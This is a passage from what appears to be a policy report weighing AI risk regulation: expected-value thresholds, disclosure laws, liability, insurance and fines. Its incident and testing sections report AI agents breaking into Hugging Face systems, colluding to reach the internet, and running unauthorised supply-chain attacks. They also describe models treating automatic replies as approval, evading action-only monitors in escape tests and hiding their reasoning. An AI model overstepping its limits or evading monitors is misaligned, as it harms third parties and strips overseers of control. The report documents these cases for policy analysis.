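Compulsion can also create dangers, such as pushing development towards a less careful country or giving officials a power that they later abuse. If the law adds a probability *q* of an equally large loss, it is worthwhile only when *p* exceeds (*C*/*H* + *q*)/*r*. Even a *q* of 1 in 10,000 raises the original threshold fivefold, to 0.125%. A law that adds as much danger as it removes isn't worth having, even if it costs nothing.

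With both changes, the threshold is 0.25%, ten times the original figure. Many people who fear superintelligence put the danger far above that, so the changes would not alter their conclusion. The changes might alter the conclusion of someone who puts the danger at 0.1%.

A harder problem arises when a tiny, guessed probability is multiplied by an enormous loss. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated it in 2009 with a mugger who has forgotten his weapon, so he offers his victim an astronomical reward tomorrow for the victim's wallet today. The mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet, however little the victim believes him.

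The same thing can happen with AI. Bostrom has estimated that Earth could support at least 10^16 future human lives. If extinction counts as the loss of all of them, the benefits of the $200 billion law exceed its cost when the probability is above 1 in 5 billion. Nobody can distinguish a 1 in 5 billion chance from zero, so the formula would justify almost any law that anyone claimed might help. It would also justify the opposite law if someone guessed that faster AI development would slightly improve humanity's chance of surviving an asteroid.

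Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of AI extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics and the sizes of known asteroids. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no comparable theory, so estimates of it rest on personal judgment. We also can't tell from a forecaster's record whether their judgment is good here, because checking whether they can distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk would take thousands of similar events.

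This criticism is a strong one against anyone who presents a single figure as a measurement. But a government that refuses to estimate the probability still has to decide whether to act, and doing nothing is reasonable only if it assumes the danger is small. The formula is most useful for testing how much a conclusion depends on a guess. The exact figure doesn't matter for a light measure that passes under every estimate informed people take seriously, but supporters of a burdensome measure that passes only under the most alarming estimates need better evidence.

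### The Hugging Face incident

The most important new evidence came in July 2026, when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its internal systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that the agent had tampered with public models or datasets.

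The agent came from OpenAI. The company said the break-in happened during an internal test of its models' hacking abilities, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds that the test used GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, and that OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and made the models less likely to refuse. Investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions over roughly four and a half days.

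In September the UN's panel of 40 experts published its assessment. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, who said that a real AI system had combined an unintended goal, the skill to pursue it and an environment that let it do so. Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of AI in this way. The panel accepted that the immediate lesson concerned a lapse in basic cybersecurity, but it was more worried that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat that uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control.

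Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a failure of the model. A company asked its models to hack, removed safeguards and did not contain the models. They argue that calling this "loss of control" makes ordinary misconduct seem like a technical mystery and distracts from corporate liability, which courts already know how to apply.

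Both accounts can be true, but they support different laws. If carelessness was the main cause, the state should make developers secure their tests and pay for the damage. If training produces agents that ignore limits, better security will help only until an agent can defeat it, so the state also has a reason to regulate training.

The incident proves that a frontier model can harm a real company for days without authorisation. That is enough to justify rules on containing tests and reporting accidents, even under a standard that requires proof of harm. It is much weaker evidence of catastrophic risk, because the damage was limited and people stopped the agent, so the incident met only half of the definition of loss of control.

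### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

One incident can't show how often models behave this way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026) reports that agents with access to the real internet took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that another testing organisation also found cases that month.

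AISI had made such behaviour more likely. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that the institute had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online.

*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a more controlled test that UK AISI ran on OpenAI's model in September, before its release. Other AI models simulated the whole environment, so the test could not harm anything real. AISI asked Astra only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, with the safeguards that normally block such activity turned off. It counted how often the model attacked software projects outside the task.

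Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reports that Astra carried out a full attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, which faced a smaller set of tests. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 when AISI told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was off limits.

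Astra often requested permission before acting. The only reply was an automatic message telling it to use its best judgment. Astra sometimes treated this message as approval, even after noting that no human had written it. AISI also warned that the model may have acted differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation.

These figures can't stand in for *p* in the formula. The 29.2% attack rate comes from scenarios chosen to tempt the model, with safeguards off, so it doesn't measure the chance of an attack in ordinary use, let alone of a catastrophe. The comparison between models is more informative, as the newer one attacked more often, but the trend depends on the test. OpenAI reported that across its own evaluations Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In a later note in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that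 the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

The effect of the plainer instruction supports two opposite conclusions. A sceptic can say that a sentence or two removed most of the problem. Someone more worried can answer that the model still disobeyed an explicit instruction in 8% of those runs, and that developers run such agents in very large numbers.

UK AISI's December findings concern how good future evidence of danger will be. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by using one AI model to read another's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than expected. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible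 reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, the models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

The testers had asked the models to try to escape, so the results show what the models can do but give little evidence of what they would do unprompted. The results still weaken the case for waiting, because a government that postpones a decision usually expects to know more later, and it may know less if models become harder to monitor.

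### What 272 experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

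On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies took no new precautions. They put the chance at 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic" precautions, both estimates fell to about 12%, and no risk's estimate was below 5%.

The study defines "catastrophic" broadly, so these numbers are less alarming than they look. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would $100 billion in financial losses or lasting damage to democracy. In forecasting tournaments that counted only events killing at least 800 million people, forecasters put the probability of such an event by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%.

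The formula's result depends on how catastrophe is defined. Precautions cut the estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about 10 percentage points. If the catastrophe is a $100 billion loss, that reduction is worth $10 billion, which could justify a reporting law but not one that costs $200 billion. If it means 800 million deaths, the $200 billion law in the table is justified only if the probability of catastrophe exceeds 0.25%. The tournament estimates range from far below that threshold to above it.

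The sample is another reason for caution, because experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and each rated only the risks they knew best. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. In an earlier tournament, the typical AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the typical superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

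The study is more persuasive about who should act. For most risks, the experts placed the highest responsibility on the developers of general-purpose models and on governments and other standard-setters. Users and the public were the most exposed, but the experts thought these groups had little power to reduce the danger. That supports a duty to act, but it doesn't establish which laws would work, because the study didn't cover the effectiveness or cost of particular measures.

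### The case that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest argument that evidence like this doesn't justify drastic measures. They expect AI to transform the economy, as electricity did, but over decades. They first distinguish the invention of a new ability from its spread through society. Factory owners had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

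Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. Many American hospitals used a program that was supposed to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers checked it at one hospital and found that it had missed two-thirds of the cases. Failures like this make institutions cautious, and regulators often require them to be. If AI spreads this slowly, people will have time to notice and correct mistakes.

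Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to loss of control. They question how an AI system with a badly chosen goal would get the enormous power it has in the scenarios people fear. A company would hardly put a system in charge of a power grid before it had proved reliable in smaller jobs, and a system that misread its instructions disastrously would probably have failed those jobs first. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, since whether it is possible at all depends on disputed assumptions about how AI will develop.

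They doubt that safeguards inside a model can do much to prevent misuse. A request for a persuasive email can look the same to a model whether it comes from a salesman or a fraudster, whereas an email provider can see the same message going to thousands of strangers. Evidence about the worst misuse is also incomplete. According to Inside Privacy's summary, the international report that Bengio chairs found substantial uncertainty about how much AI increases the real-world risk of biological weapons, because there are practical obstacles to making them.

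This is why they prefer that governments build resilience by paying for better software security, stronger public health systems and early warning of accidents, all of which would be useful even if AI never became very dangerous. They think restrictions on who may build powerful models are brittle and would concentrate AI in a few companies.

The Hugging Face incident weakens the argument from slow adoption. The prototype that took part in the break-in was still in testing, and nobody had adopted it or given it a position of trust. Developers are also the fastest adopters of their own models, so a dangerous system could be operating inside a laboratory years before a hospital adopted it. An attacker needs only a copy of a model, however slowly the rest of society adopts AI.

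The incident also supports their policy, since Hugging Face said it had detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. Such defences work best where the defender can repair the damage quickly, as when a company replaces a stolen password in minutes. A country can't vaccinate everyone against a new virus in a week. For losses that come too fast to repair, resilience is more a complement to restrictions on the source than an alternative, because restrictions make the harm less likely and resilience limits the damage if it happens.

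Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed the disagreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025, which they wrote with three *AI 2027* authors. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. The two groups agreed that nobody has solved the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend, that AI should not control critical systems, and that transparency, auditing and reporting are worthwhile. They also agreed that a sufficiently powerful AI, if someone built and deployed it soon, would not be a normal technology. The remaining dispute is largely about whether that will happen soon.

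### The argument that governments are losing their chance

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that a government could lose its ability to act on what it learns if it waits for the dispute to resolve itself, though waiting might otherwise be reasonable. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the draft agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence. His argument assumes only that governments might one day want a halt, not that one is justified now.

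A government that wanted to restrain AI could currently locate most of the hardware involved, because most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres and a handful of factories make nearly all of the advanced chips. Training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 of these chips.

Barnett identifies 15 developments that could end this situation and rates how hard each would be to undo. He considers political obstacles, such as the influence of AI companies or a state's refusal to admit inspectors, reversible. The spread of chips to untracked owners would be difficult to reverse. Improvements in training methods would be almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget them. He cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls between threefold and sixtyfold each year. At the highest rate, a model that takes 100,000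 chips to train today would take about 28 in two years.

Creating a catastrophically dangerous model would be just as permanent. A model that took a vast data centre to train can run on a few chips, and the weights of the largest openly published models fit on an ordinary hard drive. Training also leaves many copies on different machines, and a developer that deleted them all couldn't prove it to a rival country.

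Nobody knows in advance where these thresholds are. Officials don't know how many untracked chips would be too many, and before a model is trained, they don't know what it will be able to do. Barnett concludes that they should act early to keep their options open. He recommends steps that don't stop anyone from building AI: tracking chips, keeping the chip industry concentrated, developing ways to verify what chips are doing, making developers report their models' abilities and any incidents, and talking to rival governments.

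Economists have long recognised the value of keeping an option open. Suppose these steps cost $5 billion, and that without them there is a one in ten chance that governments lose the ability to restrain AI. Suppose also that restraint, if governments later needed it, would halve the risk of extinction. If each life is valued at $1 million, the steps are worth their cost when the probability of extinction exceeds 0.00125%, a twentieth of the threshold for the $200 billion law. These inputs are invented and the warning about tiny probabilities still applies, but the case for a much cheaper measure doesn't need to depend on such an extreme guess.

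The argument is weak on timing, because if the point of no return is invisible, someone can say in any year that governments must act before it is too late, and no observation will prove them wrong. The argument is therefore persuasive only while the steps it supports impose little burden, and some may impose more. Barnett suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and having them rent computing power from large data centres instead, which would make universities and new companies more dependent on a few cloud firms. Surveillance powers can also be hard to reverse, and a sceptic can fairly ask why the argument treats only the loss of restraint as irreversible.

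Barnett and the two sceptics nonetheless make similar proposals for gathering information. Barnett wants mandatory reporting of AI capabilities and incidents, along with protection for whistleblowers, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce their uncertainty about AI by similar means. They disagree about hardware. Barnett regards the concentration of the chip industry as an asset that governments should preserve, while Narayanan and Kapoor warn that keeping AI in few hands creates single points of failure.

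## Liability, disclosure laws and fines

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to disclose some of the information that Barnett and the sceptics want governments to gather. These laws and the much older right of injured people to sue are the mildest forms of compulsion that developers face. If they made developers careful enough, a government would have little reason to consider licences or shutdown orders.

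### How negligence works for a developer

Tort law lets injured people sue whoever wronged them, and it already applies to AI companies. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that an American company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably endanger, including people who never bought anything from it. To win a negligence case, an injured person must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury.

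A 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour gave American courts a formula for reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Suppose better containment for a hacking test costs $5 million and would prevent a 1% chance of $2 billion in damage. The expected loss is $20 million, so a developer that skips the precaution is negligent under this formula. Courts seldom have such exact numbers. They also consider whether the defendant followed the industry's usual safety practices and whether it broke a safety law.

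In a hypothetical case described by van der Merwe and colleagues (2024), researchers ask a model to write a computer worm during a test, and the worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment. The Hugging Face break-in closely resembles this case. Narayan (2026) reports in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that in July, OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to stay isolated from one another, found an unintended way to communicate and worked together to reach the internet. The detailed record of their actions would make it unusually easy to prove what caused the harm. Proving the right kind of loss might be harder, because American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial damage.

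Misuse cases are less predictable. If a criminal uses a model to attack a bank, the developer will argue that the criminal caused the harm. Courts usually accept this defence only if the misuse was unforeseeable, and van der Merwe and colleagues point out that developers' own warnings about misuse make that hard to claim. But some courts have protected gun makers from liability even for foreseeable shootings. Tort law also varies by state, so the same attack could lead to a large award in one state and none in another.

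Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. Applied to AI, it would spare victims from proving carelessness in a field that few jurors understand. But courts are reluctant to extend the rule to new activities. It could also discourage useful work, because a developer would pay for all the harm its models cause while collecting only part of the benefit they bring to other people.

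### Where lawsuits stop working

The limit on what a company can lose applies to lawsuits too. Suppose a developer worth $300 billion can spend $10 billion to remove a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected loss to the world is $100 billion, so under Hand's formula the developer would clearly be negligent to refuse. But the developer can lose at most $300 billion, so its own expected loss is no more than $3 billion. A company that cared only about money would save the $10 billion and accept the risk. If the catastrophe were extinction, the developer would pay nothing, because no one would be left to sue or to hear the case.

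Lawsuits have other weaknesses even when the damage is smaller. If a criminal uses a model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Cases can take years, and most end in private settlements that set no precedent for other developers. How much liability deters a developer also depends on its own estimate of the danger, so the developers that underestimate the danger most will be the most eager to proceed. The threat of a lawsuit can also discourage developers from investigating dangers, because an investigation could leave documents proving that they knew.

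As a partial remedy, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. These damages would make the developer pay for the risk it imposed on others, since it could never afford to pay for a catastrophe after the fact. The proposal depends on small accidents coming before large ones, and on juries being able to judge how close a small accident came to being a large one.

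Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law can support regulation but can't replace it. Its advantages are that a jury can judge a precaution nobody had thought of when the legislature last met, and that many courts are harder to lobby than one agency.

### Compulsory insurance

A state can also require developers to insure themselves against the harm they may cause. If the law requires $10 billion of cover and an insurer estimates a 1% chance of a full claim each year, the insurer must charge at least $100 million a year to break even. If the developer halves the risk, the insurer can charge $50 million. Managers will find that yearly saving easier to take seriously than a lawsuit that may never happen.

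Mandatory insurance works only if the insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one, which requires access to the company and staff who understand its work. Otherwise the insurer will charge both the same price, and insurance may make matters worse, because the careless developer no longer pays for its own accidents. The insurer also needs enough information to estimate the risk. The required cover must exceed what the developer could pay by itself, or insurance will help victims collect their money but do nothing about the largest harms.

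American nuclear law offers a model for pooling a risk that no single insurer would take. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each plant must carry private insurance, currently $500 million. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the country must contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Each owner therefore has money at stake in the others' safety, which is one reason the industry's mutual inspections have worked as well as they have. Above that total, the owners' liability ends and Congress decides what to do.

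Frontier AI would be harder to insure than a nuclear reactor. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor's pumps fail, but insurers have almost no history of claims for rogue AI agents. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from their business policies. Compulsory cover might improve safety for accidents costing up to tens of billions of dollars, if insurers would sell it. For costlier accidents, the state has to influence developers before the harm occurs.

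### The disclosure laws

American states have mostly tried to regulate frontier AI by making developers publish information. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces a shift in state bills from liability to transparency, partly in response to the fight over SB 1047. California passed the first of the new laws, SB 53, in September 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. The EU's AI Act covers far more than frontier models, but it contains comparable duties for general-purpose AI.

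| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | Same | Same | More than 10^25 for the strictest duties; the Commission can add others |
| Companies covered | Revenue above $500 million for most duties | Largely the same, with an exemption for university research | Closely modelled on California | Any size |
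| Deadline for reporting accidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
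| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about dangerous models, how it protects model weights and how it manages risks from using its models internally. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe any part outside evaluators played in them. It must also send the state's emergency office a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

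SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escaping control.

California's definition of a reportable accident is narrow. An escape from control counts if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke deception and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in and the damage was limited, so OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report the most important AI incident of 2026 to California. The narrow wording was deliberate. An analysis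 by the California Legislature lists late changes to the bill that limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

An amendment signed in March 2026 brought New York's law closely into line with California's, according to the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. New York still gives developers much less time to report an accident than California does. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* adds that New York's law applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in the state. That limit may help it survive the kind of constitutional challenge brought against California's pork rules.

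Illinois went further on checking compliance by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe this duty as the law's main innovation in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that whistleblower protection starts in 2027, a year before the audits. The 72-hour deadline in the table comes from Particle News's summary of the bill, which notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Unlike the White House accord, the Illinois law lets the state penalize a developer that never hires its auditor.

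The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it and publish a summary of the data used to train it. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, its developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good security. A developer can demonstrate compliance by following a Code of Practice. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, but both must still obey the Act. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that the European rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

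The European Commission also has much stronger powers than an American attorney general has under the state laws. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by a free-market research institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. A law that requires developers to describe their safety tests and carry them out can stay the same while the tests improve, whereas a particular test required in 2024 might have been useless by 2026. The weakness of a transparency law is that the developer still decides what to promise.

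### Enforcement so far

*Simple summary of AI Safety laws* (Miller, Matilda and PauseAI UK, 2026) noted in January that nobody had yet tested the penalties in these laws. A month later, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI was confident it had complied (Fortune, 2026). The two sides disagreed about whether the framework, which OpenAI had worded ambiguously, required the safeguards for any model with strong hacking skills or only for one that could also work alone for long periods.

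California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, increased his scrutiny of OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced at the end of September that his office had subpoenaed the company for information. He sued in mid-November, and the department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

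According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), the state's suit calls OpenAI a public nuisance. Public nuisance is a centuries-old legal term for conduct that unreasonably interferes with something the whole public has a right to, such as safety. A state can bring a nuisance claim without finding an individual victim, and a judge can order the defendant to remove the danger as well as pay. Nuisance law may therefore give California a stronger remedy than SB 53's fines, but a slow one. Californian counties and cities brought a nuisance case against makers of lead paint in 2000 and settled it in 2019.

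The European record is even shorter, since the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began only in August 2026.

### What a fine costs a large developer

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine of $1 million equals about ten and a half minutes of revenue. The $3 million maximum for a repeated violation in New York or Illinois equals about half an hour. The EU's maximum of 3% of annual revenue would be $1.5 billion, or about eleven days.

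In the race game, a fine deterred haste only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeded the gain from haste. Suppose this company can earn an extra $30 million by skipping a safety step and releasing a model early. A single $1 million fine wouldn't deter it, even if detection were certain. To deter it, California would have to prove more than thirty separate violations and win the maximum fine for each. A $1.5 billion fine would deter it if the chance of detection were above 2%.

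Fixed fines also burden the smallest companies the law covers most heavily. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is more than 17 hours of income, about a hundred times the burden on the larger company. A fine set as a percentage of revenue avoids this and keeps pace with a fast-growing industry. But it can produce absurd results if a regulator applies it to trivial mistakes, so the law needs rules that match the penalty to the offence.

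Supporters of SB 53 can fairly reply that the law is meant to produce information, and that its fine isn't meant to match the harm a catastrophe would cause. A company with lawyers, investors and government customers usually obeys a clear legal duty even when the penalty is small. This argument is persuasive for simple duties, such as publishing a document on time, but less so when obeying would mean delaying an important release.

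### What else gives disclosure laws force

A published safety framework can be more useful to a plaintiff than to the regulator. If a model injures someone, the victim's lawyer can compare what the developer promised with what it did, and a jury may treat the gap as evidence of negligence. American courts also order each side to hand over relevant documents before trial, a process called discovery. Plaintiffs can use it to obtain risk assessments that a law forces a company to write, so the state no longer depends on the company choosing to investigate itself. Miller and colleagues consider this effect on liability slight and indirect, because the laws give victims no new right to sue. But a $1 million fine might matter less to a developer than a document that helps persuade a jury to award $100 million.

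Employees can also put pressure on developers. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. A large developer must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on its investigation. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway.

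These protections don't cover contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill, or a safety researcher who goes to a newspaper. They also don't help an employee who doesn't know what the law requires, which is more likely when the company's framework is vague. Still, an attorney general with a small staff is unlikely to discover a skipped safety test without help, and one well-placed employee can raise the chance of detection more than a team of inspectors reading published reports.

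SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company can therefore face a penalty for telling customers its models are under control if its own staff have told it otherwise.

These rules give developers a reason to promise little in their safety frameworks, because bigger promises expose them to fines, lawsuits and embarrassment. MichaelDickens (2026) warns in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* that a duty to follow safety frameworks may lead companies to publish weak ones. Regulators could limit this by setting a minimum standard for what a framework must promise, and insurers or large customers could insist on more.

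### Regulating uses, models or companies

These laws place most of their duties on companies that train very large models. Some people would rather regulate how AI is used. Lorica prefers existing industry rules, and a bipartisan task force in the House of Representatives favoured regulating AI sector by sector in a December 2024 report. Under this approach, the medical regulator would check a program that reads X-rays, and the banking regulator would check one that approves loans. Each agency knows the harms in its own field, and harmless uses of powerful models don't require needless paperwork.

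Rules on use work well for those harms, but they would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because the prototype had no customers and was not part of any regulated industry. A hospital that installs a chatbot also cannot find out whether the underlying model can help design a virus, since only the developer can test for that before release.

A rule based on models puts the duty on the developer, who can carry it out and can calculate before training whether a model will exceed 10^26 operations. But computation is a poor measure of danger. A fixed threshold can cover large models that pose no unusual risk and miss small ones that do, as o1-mini showed. The EU reduces this problem by letting the Commission designate models below its threshold.

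Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should regulate companies rather than individual models. Much of the danger comes from how a developer behaves as an organisation, such as how it guards its research, uses unreleased models and responds when its safety staff object. Those risks don't come from any single model, and developers now combine and update models so often that it can be hard to tell where one ends and the next begins. Banking law offers a precedent, since supervisors examine a bank's management and reserves as well as its loans. A threshold based on research spending would also exempt universities and new companies, however cleverly they trained their models.

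That last advantage also leads to the main objection. If the cost of reaching a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a small company will eventually build something that only the largest companies can build today, and the law won't cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach therefore suits dangers that the largest companies will encounter first, at the frontier. It works much less well for widely available models, for which the state may need rules on use or the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

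The state laws combine tests of the model with tests of the company. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by computing power and a large one by revenue. Revenue is a strange choice, because a company that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would escape most of the law. A test based on research spending would include it. The California legislature seems to have expected such problems, since it told the state's technology department to review the definitions every year, beginning by January 2027.

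### Whether weak laws lead to stronger ones

Some people support these laws mainly for the later policies they might make possible. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a critical first step that will produce the evidence those policies need. The law leaves companies to design their own precautions and lets public bodies check what they say. If the reports are alarming, legislators will know more about what to require, and the state will already have officials who can interpret a safety framework.

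Others fear that a mild law will satisfy politicians, who will then lose interest in the subject. MichaelDickens, who wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence until someone proves it safe, reviewed the evidence and found it inconclusive. Strong rules followed some weak ones but not others, and where they did, a change in public opinion may have caused both. The most rigorous study he found, a 1983 review of whether people who grant a small request become more willing to grant a large one, had mixed results. He supports weak laws anyway, but would rather work on strong ones.

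The history of American drug law supports the view that weak disclosure laws can lead to stronger ones, though in this case it took a disaster. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 mainly required honest labels, but it also created an agency whose officials came to see what the law lacked. In 1937 a company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people. Officials could seize the product only because its maker had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it did not. A year later, Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

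In 1965 Congress required a mild health warning on every cigarette packet. The warning was better than none, but the same law barred the states from requiring any other, including stronger ones. Tobacco companies later argued in court that smokers had read the warning and accepted the risk.

American AI law has so far moved mostly in the optimists' direction. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the three state laws look intentionally coordinated, with Illinois adding audits to what California and New York had done. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, reports in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that California has since passed measures to set standards for AI auditors and bar unregistered ones from working. State legislators had removed outside audits from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act before passing them,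 but revived the idea within a year.

CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contained the shutdown requirement from SB 1047. It also found that the most demanding state proposals have generally failed, while modest ones that resemble existing company practice have passed.

The 1965 cigarette law is a reason to check whether a mild law bars further requirements. A federal AI statute that copied SB 53 and cancelled stronger state laws could have the same effect as the cigarette law. SB 53 stops California's cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but the state legislature can still go further.

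## Prior approval, shutdown orders and bans

Prior approval, shutdown orders and bans let the state decide whether a developer may train or release a model, whereas a disclosure law leaves that decision to the developer. The three measures apply at different times and rely on different evidence.

| | Prior approval | Shutdown order | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A developer wants to train or release a model that the law covers | A dangerous event or discovery | A system fits a definition in the law |
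| Who decides | A regulator, model by model | An official or a judge, sometimes within hours | The legislature, in advance |
| Who must prove what | The developer must show that the model is safe enough | The state must usually show that the model is dangerous | A prosecutor must show that the system fits the definition |
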